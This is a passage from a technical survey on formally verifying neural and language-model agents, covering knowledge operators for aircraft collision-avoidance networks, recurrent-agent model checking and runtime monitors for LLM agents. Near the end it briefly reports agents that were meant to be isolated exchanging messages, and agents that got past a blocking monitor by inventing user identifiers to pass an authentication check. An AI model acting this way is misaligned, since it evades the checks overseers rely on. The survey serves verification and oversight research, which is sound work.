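In one set of tests, Yan and colleagues start the aircraft 50 ft apart and reward safety, trust and low fuel consumption. The equilibria give separations of 82, 123 and 199 ft for games of two, three and four steps. With uncertainty about both pilots' trust, the four-step game has 36,639 states and took almost 25 minutes to construct. These results hold for a single starting state, whereas VENMAS covers every real-valued altitude in a 4 ft range.

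The order of events also differs. In Yan and colleagues' model, which extends the VENMAS code, agents observe before they act. This order fits the running times of the original tests better than the printed definition does, so VENMAS probably computes an advisory before the first acceleration. If the pilots instead spent the first second following "clear of conflict", accelerating at no more than 3 ft/s² each, aircraft that start about 50 ft apart could be no more than 93 ft apart after two steps, and both formulas would be false.

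The problem of information also remains unsolved in the game, because its strategies may depend on the full state, including everything missing from the networks' percepts. Yan and colleagues leave partial observation to later work.

### Does the ownship know that it is safe?

The conference's record of the paper by Akintunde and colleagues lists "reasoning about knowledge" among its keywords, but the paper's specification language has no knowledge operator K. Kouvaros's overview describes logics of time and knowledge for symbolic agents, but only bounded versions of CTL and ATL for neural ones. However, neural interpreted systems have local states, so the usual definition of knowledge still applies. K_own φ is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable state where the ownship has the same climb rate and advisory as in that global state.

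The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the ownship can reach two states with the same climb rate and the advisory "clear of conflict". The intruder is 150 ft above in the first state and 90 ft above in the second, and the ownship is safe only in the first. Even there, K_own safe is false, because the ownship's local state does not rule out the second state. The network receives the altitude as an input but outputs only one of nine advisories, so most of that information never reaches the pilot's local state.

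The published starting states include a similar pair. If neither pilot accelerates in the first second, the separation grows from 92 ft to 102 ft in one case and from 88 ft to 98 ft in the other. The ownship's climb rate is −5 ft/s in both. If the network also gives the same advisory in both, the ownship is safe at 102 ft but does not know it, because it cannot tell the two cases apart.

A tool could search for such pairs. To check whether a safe ownship always knows that it is safe after k steps, it would look for two runs that satisfy these constraints:

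- Both runs start in permitted states and last k steps.
- The first ends with a separation of at least 101 ft.
- The second ends with a separation of at most 100 ft.
- The ownship's climb rate and advisory are the same at the end of both.

The extra foot avoids a strict inequality. The rest is a second copy of the k-step constraints and the equations that link the two local states. The method therefore needs no new mathematics, but it doubles the number of networks. Engineers check diagnosability the same way, with two copies of a system.

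Claims of ignorance need the second run, as do claims that an agent knows something whenever it is true. The K is redundant in "if the advisory is to climb, the ownship knows that the intruder is not just above it", because the advisory is part of the ownship's local state, so this formula doesn't need the second run. The K was also redundant in the positive part of the submarine's diagnosis formula.

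### Runs of different lengths

The search above compares only runs of the same length, but the definition of K covers all reachable states, at whatever step they occur. The search therefore assumes that the ownship knows how many seconds have passed since the encounter began. The variable τ counts the seconds, but it belongs to the environment's state, not the pilot's.

The assumption can change the answer. At the start of the 90 ft test, the ownship has a climb rate of −5 ft/s and the advisory "clear of conflict", and it is unsafe. Suppose neither aircraft accelerates for two seconds and the advisory stays the same. The separation is then about 110 ft, so the ownship is safe, but its local state is the same as at the start. Under the standard definition, it therefore does not know that it is safe. A search that compares only two-step runs would never consider the starting state, and might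 report that the ownship knows it is safe.

Such a search can therefore overstate knowledge, but its findings of ignorance are correct because any pair of indistinguishable states it finds is real. To support a claim of knowledge, the tool would have to compare runs of every length. In this scenario, 25 steps would cover the whole encounter, since τ then reaches zero, but VENMAS managed only five steps with single runs.

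The modeller could also put a clock in the pilot's local state. The same-step search would then be correct by definition, but the clock is realistic only if the pilot has some way of knowing when the encounter began.

### How the percept decides the answer

The definition of a neural interpreted system allows percepts to be tuples of any real numbers. A modeller could therefore store the network's nine scores instead of the advisory with the highest score. At least one score would almost certainly differ between 150 ft and 90 ft, even if only in the sixth decimal place. The local states would then differ, so the ownship would "know" that it was safe at 150 ft. Almost any claim of knowledge about the altitude would be true for the same reason, although no pilot could read the altitude from such differences.

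ReLU units do not always preserve this much information. A network that outputs max(0, h) gives the exact height of an intruder above the ownship, but outputs 0 for every intruder at the same level or below. Knowledge then depends on where the network's output is constant, which has little to do with what information anyone can use.

Even the climb rate may reveal too much about an aircraft's history. In the published tests it always starts at exactly −5 ft/s and changes by a few fixed amounts, so a value such as −14.33 ft/s fits only a few histories. A claim of knowledge that depends on such a value would no longer hold if the starting climb rate varied slightly. Starting from a range of climb rates would be more realistic and remove some of this spurious knowledge.

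One remedy is to round real values before comparing them, so that, for example, climb rates between −6 and −4 ft/s count as the same. This leaves the logic unchanged but creates an arbitrary boundary at each end of the range. Another is to treat two readings as indistinguishable if they differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.07, a reading of 0.15 is indistinguishable from both 0.10 and 0.20, but 0.10 and 0.20 can be told apart. Indistinguishability is then no longer an equivalence relation, and an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

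The modeller also has to choose the local state of a symbolic agent, as in the dining cryptographers and submarine examples. But an engineer can read a list of Boolean variables and judge whether the agent could act on each one. For a real-valued output of a trained network, a K formula means little until someone decides how finely the agent can read that output.

### Methods for knowledge with infinitely many states

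No published tool appears to check K formulas on neural interpreted systems, but several methods handle parts of the problem. *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*, by Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues, presents a method for checking knowledge in programs whose variables can have infinitely many values. Each variable has a list of the agents who can observe it, and an agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible state where the variables the agent observes have their actual values. The method translates claims about knowledge into first-order logic and passes them to an automatic solver.

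Formulas can express what an agent knows after a program has run and what it knows beforehand about the result. They can nest one agent's knowledge inside another's, and programs can contain tests on knowledge. An earlier method by Gorogiannis and colleagues handled only knowledge after the run, without nesting or tests on knowledge. Rajaona and colleagues applied their method to the dining cryptographers and to a puzzle in which two people work out a birthday from what the other does not know.

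A ReLU network is also a short program without loops, so in principle this method could treat a pilot as an agent who observes only the advisory. An engineer would have to add max(0, z) to the language as a basic function, because every agent can see which branch of an "if" statement the program takes. If each ReLU unit were an "if" statement, the pilot would learn which units were on. Agents also have perfect recall in this semantics, so a pilot would remember all earlier advisories.

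In *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio start from interpreted systems with infinitely many local states, for which model checking is undecidable in general. They rank an agent's local states by how much information each contains. K_i φ is true if φ holds in every reachable state whose information is compatible with the agent's current information. It is false if φ fails in some reachable state where the agent has no more information than it has now. Otherwise it is undefined.

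One example in the paper is a version of the muddy children puzzle in which a child may be unable to see some of the others or tell whether they are playing. If child 1 cannot see child 3, then "child 1 knows that child 3, if playing, is muddy" is undefined. This third truth value is meant to allow checking a smaller model in place of the original, since any formula that is true or false in the smaller model has the same value in the original. Ranges of climb rates might serve as a pilot's less informative local states, but the logic has no temporal operators, and the paper's examples contain no neural networks.

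*On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) generalizes the comparison of states. An observer keeps an estimate, the set of states the system may be in, and must be able to tell apart the two states in each pair on a given list. For fault diagnosis, each pair contains a normal state and a faulty one. The search for a safe and an unsafe run with the same local state fits this scheme.

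### Belief in neural agents

For neural agents, the closest published work uses probabilities. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which one agent sees only the percept from its network, while its opponent sees everything. For each local state of the first agent, the paper defines the set of compatible environment states, which is the counterpart of indistinguishability. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over that set, and the agent updates this belief after every action and percept.

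Their main example is a car approaching a pedestrian. A ReLU network takes two successive positions of the pedestrian and classifies the intention to cross as unlikely, likely or very likely. The method computes the region of positions that leads to each classification. These regions have straight edges and irregular shapes. Checking a K formula about the car would require the same regions, because the car knows whatever is true in every reachable position that produces its current percept.

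In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), a pursuer learns from its neural network which of nine cells it is in, but not its exact location or anything about the evader. The computed strategies still let the pursuer catch the evader with positive probability. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) applies the approach to VerticalCAS with one equipped aircraft. The pilot observes the advisory but not the altitudes, and may depart from the advisory based on a belief about the altitudes.

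Certainty under such a belief differs slightly from K. A belief depends on the whole history of percepts, and Yan and colleagues also update it using an assumed strategy for the opponent. If the opponent plays differently, the agent may be certain of something false, whereas K_i φ always implies φ. But belief is more useful for choosing actions, because it lets the agent distinguish a remote possibility of danger from a serious one.

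*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a condition that resembles K more closely. Its example is an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from sensor readings. A calibration step makes the perception network return a set of possible positions instead of a single one, and a "shield" permits only actions that are safe from every position in the set. The pilot would therefore act on something like knowledge that the action is safe. But the set comes from calibration data and can miss the true position, so the guarantee is statistical. The method estimates overall safety by model checking a probabilistic summary of the network's behaviour.

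Researchers have also begun to define K for other kinds of AI agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives it from a function that specifies what each agent observes, and defines group knowledge in the usual way. The Imperial line of work has meanwhile moved towards richer temporal requirements. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, covers agents with memory in partially observable environments. Knowledge would be natural to specify there, but LTL has no knowledge operator.

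## Neural agents with memory

A spacecraft that can measure only its altitude cannot tell from one reading whether it is falling. VerticalCAS avoids this problem because the climb rate is one of its inputs. An agent without such an input has to remember earlier readings, and a recurrent neural network can do this by keeping a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network computes an action and a new hidden state from the old hidden state and the latest observation, so its action can depend on everything it has observed.

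Two hidden units are enough for the spacecraft. Let x_t be the altitude at step t, and let both units start at 0:

u_t = max(0, x_t),  v_t = max(0, u_{t−1} − x_t).

The first unit stores the altitude, and the second computes the drop since the previous step. The network fires the engine with force v_t. If the altitude goes from 0.9 to 0.7, the force at the second step is 0.2. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the force is 0, even though the latest observation is 0.7 in both cases.

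### Unrolling the network

The Imperial group's first method for such agents came from Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. For a fixed number of steps, they replace the recurrent network with a larger one that has no memory and receives all the observations at once. This is called unrolling. For the spacecraft's second step, the unrolled network computes

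max(0, max(0, x_1) − x_2).

Its first layer computes u_1 and passes x_2 on unchanged, and its second layer computes v_2. A third step would need another layer and another input. Its outputs match the original network's, so the MILP encoding for networks without memory still works.

The resulting program grows faster than the number of steps. A closed-loop check needs the agent's action at every step, and the 2019 method builds a separate unrolled network for each action, so eight steps take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. The early layers must also carry the observations that later layers will use. In the group's pendulum test, the program grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight. A variant that multiplied every observation by the network's weights at the start needed 11,130, because it had to carry 16 numbers for each observation not yet used.

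The tool, RNSVerify, checks two kinds of bounded LTL formula. One requires a condition to hold after exactly k steps, and the other requires one condition to hold until another does, within k steps. Neither kind can contain nested temporal operators. In the test, a network with 16 hidden units pushes a pendulum left or right with a fixed force. The formula requires that after n steps the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left. Checks of up to eight steps took at most 32 seconds with the smaller encoding and at most 693 seconds with the larger one.

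In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and motionless. The agent pushes it left three times in a row, and it ends up leaning 0.046 radians to the left, just past the limit of π/70. The agent did not really need memory for this task, since it observed the angular velocity as well as the angle.

### Reusing the hidden state

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repeated copies. Its MILP has variables for the hidden state at each step, and the constraints for the next step use these variables. For the spacecraft's second step, the MILP already contains u_1, so the encoding adds only u_2 and v_2. The number of variables therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, although the solving time can still grow exponentially.

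The same paper gives the group's first method for proving that a recurrent agent is safe forever. It uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and that the system cannot leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is always safe. The method tests whether the set of all safe states is such an invariant. It computes every action the agent could take after any sequence of observations from safe states, then checks whether these actions always lead from safe states to safe states.

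The system may still be safe if the check fails, because the check, as printed, combines every safe state with every possible action, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a cart must stay near the centre of a track and its agent always pushes it towards the centre. The agent pushes right when the cart is on the left, so the check also considers pushing right at the right-hand edge of the safe region. That would take the cart outside, so the check fails, although the agent never pushes right there. The paper is a short extended abstract and reports no experiments.

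### Several agents and full LTL

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach to several agents with memory. Each agent may see only part of the environment, and the environment may have several possible next states. A requirement can be any LTL formula whose basic propositions are linear inequalities about the environment's state.

For bounded formulas, the tool first tries *bound propagation through time*. This computes a lowest and a highest value for each variable, uses them to compute the ranges at the next step, and so on. It is fast, but it ignores connections between variables. The paper illustrates this with a small recurrent network:

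y_1 = max(0, x_2 − x_1),  y_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2),  z_t = max(0, y_1 − y_2 + z_{t−1}).

The inputs x_1 and x_2 lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and z starts at 0. Bounding y_1 and y_2 separately gives y_1 ≤ 1 and y_2 ≥ 0, which shows only that y_1 − y_2 is at most 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at each step, which proves that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. The true value of z is always 0, because y_1 − y_2 is never positive. It equals −2x_1 if x_2 is larger than x_1, and −(x_1 + x_2) otherwise.

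If the ranges do not settle the question, the tool uses *recursive MILP*, which extends the 2023 encoding to several agents and keeps the connections exact. *Adaptive splitting* then uses the ranges to simplify the program. In the example, x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the unit for y_2 is always on, and the tool can replace y_2 with x_1 + x_2 without using a binary variable.

### Proving and refuting unbounded formulas

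For formulas without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues adapt three procedures from bounded model checking, which searches runs of limited length for proofs and violations.

*Simple-path unrolling* replaces "eventually" with "within k steps". If every run reaches the goal within k steps, F goal is true. If some run does not, the answer is unknown, because that run may reach the goal later. G safe is false if any run reaches an unsafe state within k steps. Otherwise, the answer is again unknown.

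*Lasso search* refutes F goal by finding a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. The system can then repeat the loop forever. Both the environment's state and the agents' hidden states have to match, since an agent with a different hidden state may act differently the second time.

The printed algorithm instead computes the set of states that the system can be in after each number of steps without having reached the goal, and reports a loop if two of these sets overlap. Suppose an agent starts on square 1 or 2, moves one square right at each step and has to reach square 4. After one step it is on square 2 or 3. Square 2 is in both sets, so the algorithm reports a loop, although every run reaches square 4 within three steps. The paper's definition of a lasso correctly requires a single run to visit the same state twice, and a MILP can express this, so the implementation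 may be right.

The third procedure looks for *inductive invariants* in two ways. The first search, like the group's 2018 procedure, starts from the initial states and adds reachable states until the set stops growing. The second starts from every conceivable state and computes which states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. If all of those states are safe after some number of steps, only the earlier steps need a separate check.

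The table shows what each procedure can establish. U is the "until" operator from the submarine's diagnosability formula. In ψ R φ, φ must hold up to and including the first step where ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does.

| Procedure | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-path unrolling | F φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ | G φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ |
| Lasso search | none | F φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ |
| Inductive invariants | G φ, ψ R φ | F φ, ψ U φ |

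Each entry means only that the procedure succeeds for some systems. Bound propagation can help prove a formula, but it cannot show that a formula is false, because its ranges may include states the system never reaches.

No combination of procedures can settle every case, because the unbounded problem is undecidable. The paper's proof uses a single agent that sees the whole state and an environment that copies the agent's action. Recurrent networks with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network's output will ever exceed a given threshold.

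Hosseini and colleagues also claim that the group's earlier undecidability proof, for agents without memory, contains an error because it uses a ReLU network to round numbers down. ReLU networks are continuous and rounding down is not, so no ReLU network can round down every real number correctly. But the numbers in that proof have gaps between them that avoid the problem, so the earlier result appears to stand.

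### What the experiments found

The experiments use four standard reinforcement learning tasks, the first three from the Gymnasium library and the last from PettingZoo:

| Task | Agents | Recurrent layers | Requirement | Steps searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1 | 16 units, 32 units, or two layers of 16 | the pole always stays balanced and the cart near the centre | up to 9 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 10 units, 20 units, or two layers of 10 | the pendulum is eventually almost upright | up to 20 |
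| Lunar Lander | 1 | two layers of 32 | the lander's tilt is below a limit after t steps | 1 to 10 |
| Simple Spread | 2 or 4 | two layers of 8 | the first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one | t from 0 to 9 |

The agents in the first three tasks observe positions and angles but no velocities, so memory helps them. The tool verifies piecewise linear approximations of the tasks' nonlinear equations of motion. The time limit was 10,000 seconds per check.

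Lunar Lander provides the comparison with earlier methods. These are the times in seconds for a tilt limit of π/30:

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Combined method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At five steps, the 2025 method was about 150 to 170 times faster than unrolling, depending on the limit. From four steps onward, it was between 1.3 and 4 times faster than the 2023 encoding in the figures Hosseini and colleagues report, which is less than the gain of around an order of magnitude they claim for larger numbers of steps. The larger gains came in the first three steps, where bound propagation alone settled seven of the nine cases.

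The Cart Pole results are hard to interpret. The paper reports that the network with 16 units fails for every angle limit and the two-layer network passes for all of them, and that each of these checks took less than 12 seconds. For the network with 32 units, the tool proved in 41 seconds that the angle never exceeds π/40, but it timed out for π/30 and π/10. For π/20 it stopped after eight rounds without an invariant, which under the printed algorithm means it found a violation. But an angle that never exceeds π/40 never exceeds π/20 either, so the two results cannot both be right.

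Three of the proofs for the two-layer network are also puzzling because they succeed in the first round of the search that starts from every conceivable state. At that point the set of states should still include carts 4.8 units from the centre, although the formula allows a distance of only 1 unit. The implementation may have started from a smaller set, or the starting states may have changed with the angle limit. Without an explanation, these results are weak evidence that the two-layer network is safe.

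In the pendulum test, bound propagation did not settle any case. For the network with two layers of 10 units, the checks for three of the four definitions of "almost upright" exceeded the time limit, and the fourth took 8,626 seconds. The pendulum's starting position is uncertain, so any negative verdict from the lasso search also depends on whether the tool looked for a single looping run.

Simple Spread is the only test with several agents. The tool checked two formulas about the first agent:

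F^≤t G^≤t at_landmark

G^≤t F^≤t at_landmark

The first formula means that within t steps the agent reaches a landmark and then stays at landmarks for t steps. The second means that from each of the first t steps, the agent reaches a landmark within another t steps. The paper reports the first as true and the second as false, but the first implies the second, because the two periods of t steps always overlap. The labels are probably swapped, in which case the agent keeps returning to landmarks but does not stay. Checking time grew almost exponentially with t. Both formulas are bounded, so the experiments include no unbounded formula about more than one agent.

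### Methods from 2026

Other groups have since tried different ways to avoid unrolling. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model both the controller and the system it controls as recurrent ReLU networks. They compute the set of pairs that match each starting state with the state it leads to after t steps. An engineer can read this set forwards to find where the system may go, or backwards to find which starting states lead to a crash.

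Each ReLU unit that could be on or off adds a binary variable to the description of the set. The user can limit the number of these variables, in which case the method replaces the graphs of some units with triangles that contain them. If a unit's input lies between α and β, with α negative and β positive, the triangle has area −αβ/2. The method keeps the units with the largest triangles exact. A unit with inputs from −1 to 1 has a triangle of area 0.5, while one with inputs from −0.01 to 1 has a triangle of area 0.005. The resulting set still includes every reachable state, so the method can prove safety, but the set may also include states that are not reachable. One example has a network with just 10 hidden units and runs for five steps. Any guarantee also depends on how well the second network matches the real system.

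*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how many of an agent's possible hidden states lead to a bad action, so its results are not certain. During the agent's training, the method records which hidden states occur in which environment states. It trains a classifier on these pairs, generates random hidden states, discards those it classifies as impossible, and tests the agent's action in the rest.

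On a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, 1.42% of the remaining hidden states led to a collision, close to the 1.44% found by a much slower exact method. Without the classifier, the figure was 23.87%, because most random hidden states can never occur. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method exceeded its 45-minute limit, while the estimate took a fraction of a second, apparently not counting the time to train the classifier.

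The estimates have a stated confidence of 99%, but they depend on the training runs having covered the hidden states that matter. The estimated percentage also gives rare and common hidden states equal weight, so it is not the probability of a collision in use. For several cooperating agents, the method examines each one separately and reports the worst result.

### Knowledge over hidden states

The formulas in the Imperial papers on recurrent agents describe only the environment. Hosseini and colleagues explain that they are "not interested in reasoning about the hidden states of agents", although the logic could easily include them. For example, a proposition such as "hidden unit 3 is above 0.5" could use the variable that the MILP already has for that unit. A knowledge operator would be a larger addition because it compares different runs. Hosseini and colleagues' suggestions for future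 work include ATL but no logic of knowledge.

The usual definition of K applies unchanged if an agent's local state consists of its current observation and the hidden state from the previous step.

Suppose the spacecraft observes an altitude of 0.7 and its first unit holds the previous step's altitude, 0.9. In every reachable state with these values, the craft has just descended by 0.2, so K_craft descended is true. Without memory, its local state would be only the current altitude, and the formula would be false. However, the craft's two units do not store the altitude from three steps ago, so it may not know whether it was descending then.

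Knowledge defined over hidden states usually lies between observational knowledge and perfect recall. The agent knows at least what it can infer from its latest observation. If its initial hidden state is fixed, it cannot know more than an agent that remembers every observation, because the observations determine the hidden state.

A designer could use this to find out why an agent fails. Consider the formula

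G((low ∧ descending) → K_craft descending).

If the spacecraft crashes and this formula is false, the network may have lost information it needed, and a larger memory or another sensor might help. If the formula is true, the information was available and the network responded badly to it. An LTL formula about the environment could reveal the crash but not distinguish between these causes.

Treating the hidden state as exact real numbers can make an agent seem to know too much, as with the percepts of a neural interpreted system. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1 and a hidden unit computes h_t = max(0, h_{t−1}/10 + x_t). After the observations 1, 0, 1 its value is 1.01, and its digits continue to record every observation except any zeros at the start. The agent would then have almost perfect recall, even if the rest of the network ignored this unit. The modeller would again have to decide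 how finely the agent can read its hidden state.

No published tool appears to check such formulas, but the 2025 procedures could help. To show that an agent does not know φ, a tool could use MILP to search for a pair of runs, as suggested for the two aircraft. To show that it does know φ, the tool could use an inductive invariant, which contains every state the system can reach at any step. If φ is true in all the invariant's states where the agent has a given local state, the agent knows φ in that local state. The tool would then not need to compare runs of every length. If the search from the initial states ends, the resulting invariant contains exactly the reachable states, so the tool could also use it to check claims that an agent does not know φ.

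Marzari and Marchesini's classifier predicts which hidden states can occur in a given environment state. Evaluating a knowledge formula requires the reverse, finding which environment states can occur with a given hidden state. The same pairs of environment and hidden states could be used for both, but the classifier learns from examples, so it could only estimate what an agent knows.

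## Language-model agents: what could be specified and checked

The neural agents described so far take numbers as input, such as an altitude or an angle, and their networks are small enough for a solver to analyse. A language-model agent reads text and produces text, which the surrounding software turns into messages and tool calls. No published work seems to have verified a deployed system of such agents against a formula about knowledge or strategy. But the formulas are easy to write, and an engineer can check some of them without analysing the network.

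### Three requirements for a press office

The following system is an invented illustration. A company's press office uses two language models, a planner and a worker. The planner has read a confidential file that says whether the company plans a takeover bid. It assigns tasks to the worker, which has tools for paying invoices and publishing texts. A human approver has to agree to each payment and each text. The company has three requirements:

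- The worker never comes to know whether a bid is planned: AG(¬K_worker bid ∧ ¬K_worker ¬bid).
- The worker makes a payment only if it knows that the approver has agreed: AG(pay → K_worker payok).
- The planner and the worker together have no strategy to publish a text without approval: ¬⟨⟨planner, worker⟩⟩ F(published ∧ ¬textok).

The worker's local state is its context, the text the language model receives before it chooses its next action: instructions, messages and the results of earlier tool calls. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) formalises language-model systems in similar terms. At each step, a planning agent chooses a goal and an action based on an "information context", and the system then adds the result to that context. In an interpreted system, the protocol would determine the choice and the evolution function would determine the update.

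If the worker's context records its payments, the K in the payment formula is redundant, as it was in the submarine's diagnosis formula. The formula then means only that every payment has approval. A gateway that blocks unapproved payments would satisfy it, even if the worker tried to pay every invoice it saw. If the company wants the worker to know about the approval before it tries to pay, the formula has to start from the attempt, AG(try → K_worker payok), and the software has to withhold the payment tool until the approval arrives.

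### Why the network itself is out of reach

The aircraft networks had at most a few hundred hidden units, while large language models have billions of weights. A language model also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program could only approximate the network. The errors would accumulate over many passes through the network, since the model generates its answer one token at a time and takes each token as input before producing the next. A single tool call can take hundreds of passes, whereas VENMAS handled five steps with two aircraft.

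Even with a perfect encoding, there would be no suitable description of the possible inputs. Two inequalities describe the range of starting altitudes in the aircraft tests, but no short list of inequalities describes "any email that a supplier might send". There are also no equations, like those for an aircraft's motion, for how the web pages the worker reads will change or what the people who write to it will do.

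### A model that permits whatever the software permits

The available option is to model the software around the language models. The software determines who receives each message, which tools the worker has at each moment and what the gateway checks. In each local state, the language model's protocol permits every action that the software would carry out. The engineer also reduces text to a few distinctions, such as whether the context contains an approval. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that a method called AgentVerify already works this way. It places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that may return any answer.

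Every run of the real system is then also a run of the permissive model, but the model also has many runs that the real system never produces. This assumes that the description of the software is right. As with the submarine, the model may not match the machine, and a channel that the engineer doesn't know about will be missing from the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages during an OpenAI test in July, so the system had failed a requirement about information.

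### Which verdicts carry over

Some verdicts about the permissive model also hold for the real system:

| Verdict in the permissive model | Does it hold in the real system? |
|---|---|
| Something never happens on any path | yes |
| Something happens on some path | not necessarily |
| An agent knows a plain fact | yes |
| An agent does not know a fact | not necessarily |
| A group has no strategy | yes, if the model adds options only for the group |
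| A group has a strategy | yes, if the model adds options only for the other agents |

The first row is a standard result. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) simplifies a model by removing variables and allowing every step that some value of those variables would have allowed. It proves that if a formula about all paths is true in the simplified model, it is also true in the original. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models with clocks and tests it on a simplified version of Estonia's voting system. If AG(pay → payok) is true in the press office's permissive model, no language model can make an unapproved payment there, whatever it outputs.

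If the formula is false, the counterexample may be a run that the real language model never produces. It is still useful because it shows that the software does not prevent the violation. Formulas with "eventually" will usually be false, since a language model that may do anything may also wait forever.

Positive knowledge carries over from the model to the real system because the real system has fewer reachable states for the worker to consider. This still holds when the model reduces the text to a few distinctions, because the real worker sees more detail and can rule out more states.

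For the same reasons, an agent's ignorance in the permissive model does not guarantee its ignorance in the real system. Suppose the software lets the planner assign the worker either of two tasks, updating the website or booking a meeting room. The permissive model allows either task whether or not a bid is planned, so the worker learns nothing about the bid from its task, and the secrecy formula is true. But if the real planner always books a room when a bid is planned and updates the website otherwise, only two of the four combinations occur, and the worker can infer from its task whether a bid is planned. The planner's habit has the same effect as the rigged coin at the cryptographers' dinner. The verified secrecy claim fails even though the model described the software correctly and the planner never mentioned the bid.

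Belardinelli and Lomuscio note that earlier two-valued abstraction methods preserve only the "universal" part of the logic, which excludes claims of ignorance. Their three-valued method can carry over verdicts of both "true" and "false", but only if the abstraction is "admissible". This requires that whenever the abstraction merges two states of the original system, the system can get from each to the other. An engineer can't check this without knowing how the language model behaves. The requirement also rules out merging a state with a planned bid and one without, if the plan never changes.

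A stronger check does guarantee secrecy. The engineer runs two copies of the software model, one with a planned bid and one without, and gives both the same actions and outside inputs. If every language model's context is always identical in the two copies, the worker can't know whether a bid is planned. Language models given the same text could choose the same actions, so any real run with a planned bid could also have happened without one, and vice versa. The press office fails this check as soon as the planner opens the file. To pass, the company would have to keep the file away from every language model that can influence the worker.

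### When "no strategy" can be trusted

The rules for strategies follow from the definition of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩. If the permissive model adds options only for the planner and the worker, any strategy they have to achieve a goal in the real system is also available in the model, so if they have none in the model, they have none in the real system. The default mode of MCMAS is the right one for this check because its strategies may depend on the whole global state, and for ATL with complete information, remembering past states does not let agents achieve anything more. A negative result therefore also holds for language models that remember everything they have read.

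The rule fails if the company replaces the human approver with a third language model and the engineer models the new approver permissively too. Suppose the software publishes a text automatically when no answer arrives within a day. In the permissive model, the approver can always answer in time, so the planner and the worker have no strategy to publish without approval. But the real approver might never answer requests longer than 100 pages, and then the planner and the worker could get any text published by making it long enough.

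An engineer can avoid the problem by checking AG(published → textok) instead. This formula is false in the model with the automatic rule, because the approver may fail to answer, but if it were true, it would carry over no matter which agents' options the model had enlarged. The strategy operator is more useful in the opposite direction, as in ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩ G ¬published, which means that the human approver can block all publication whatever the language models do. The model adds options only for the other agents, so a positive verdict carries over. Checking this second formula requires the uniform option, because the approver has to act on what the approver can see.

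### Temporal rules, before and during a run

Most published work on specifications for language-model agents concerns the order of events. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 13 use temporal logic as their formal basis, and the survey has no category for knowledge or strategy. The figures in the next few paragraphs come from that survey unless another source is named.

AgentProof checks workflows before they run. It extracts a graph of agents, tools and control steps from four common frameworks and checks it against rules translated into automata. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a human-approval rule similar to the press office's third requirement. A check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. But many agents choose their next step as they run, so there is no complete workflow to extract. The permissive model avoids this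 limitation by including every order of tool calls that the software allows, though it produces more false alarms.

Other tools monitor agents while they run. AgentSpec lets users write rules that block or redirect an action, and it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a logical solver while the model is generating a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C's rules can refer only to tool outputs from past steps, which is enough to express "no payment before approval". ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is, and in driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. *AgentLTL* (2026)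 uses recorded runs to measure how well agents comply with procedures and to train them to comply.

Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough. In one study of customer-service tasks, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor closed one route, the agents found another, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The study used only one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies. Still, the result supports checking the software in advance, because checking AG ¬bad covers every route in the model, including those no agent has tried.

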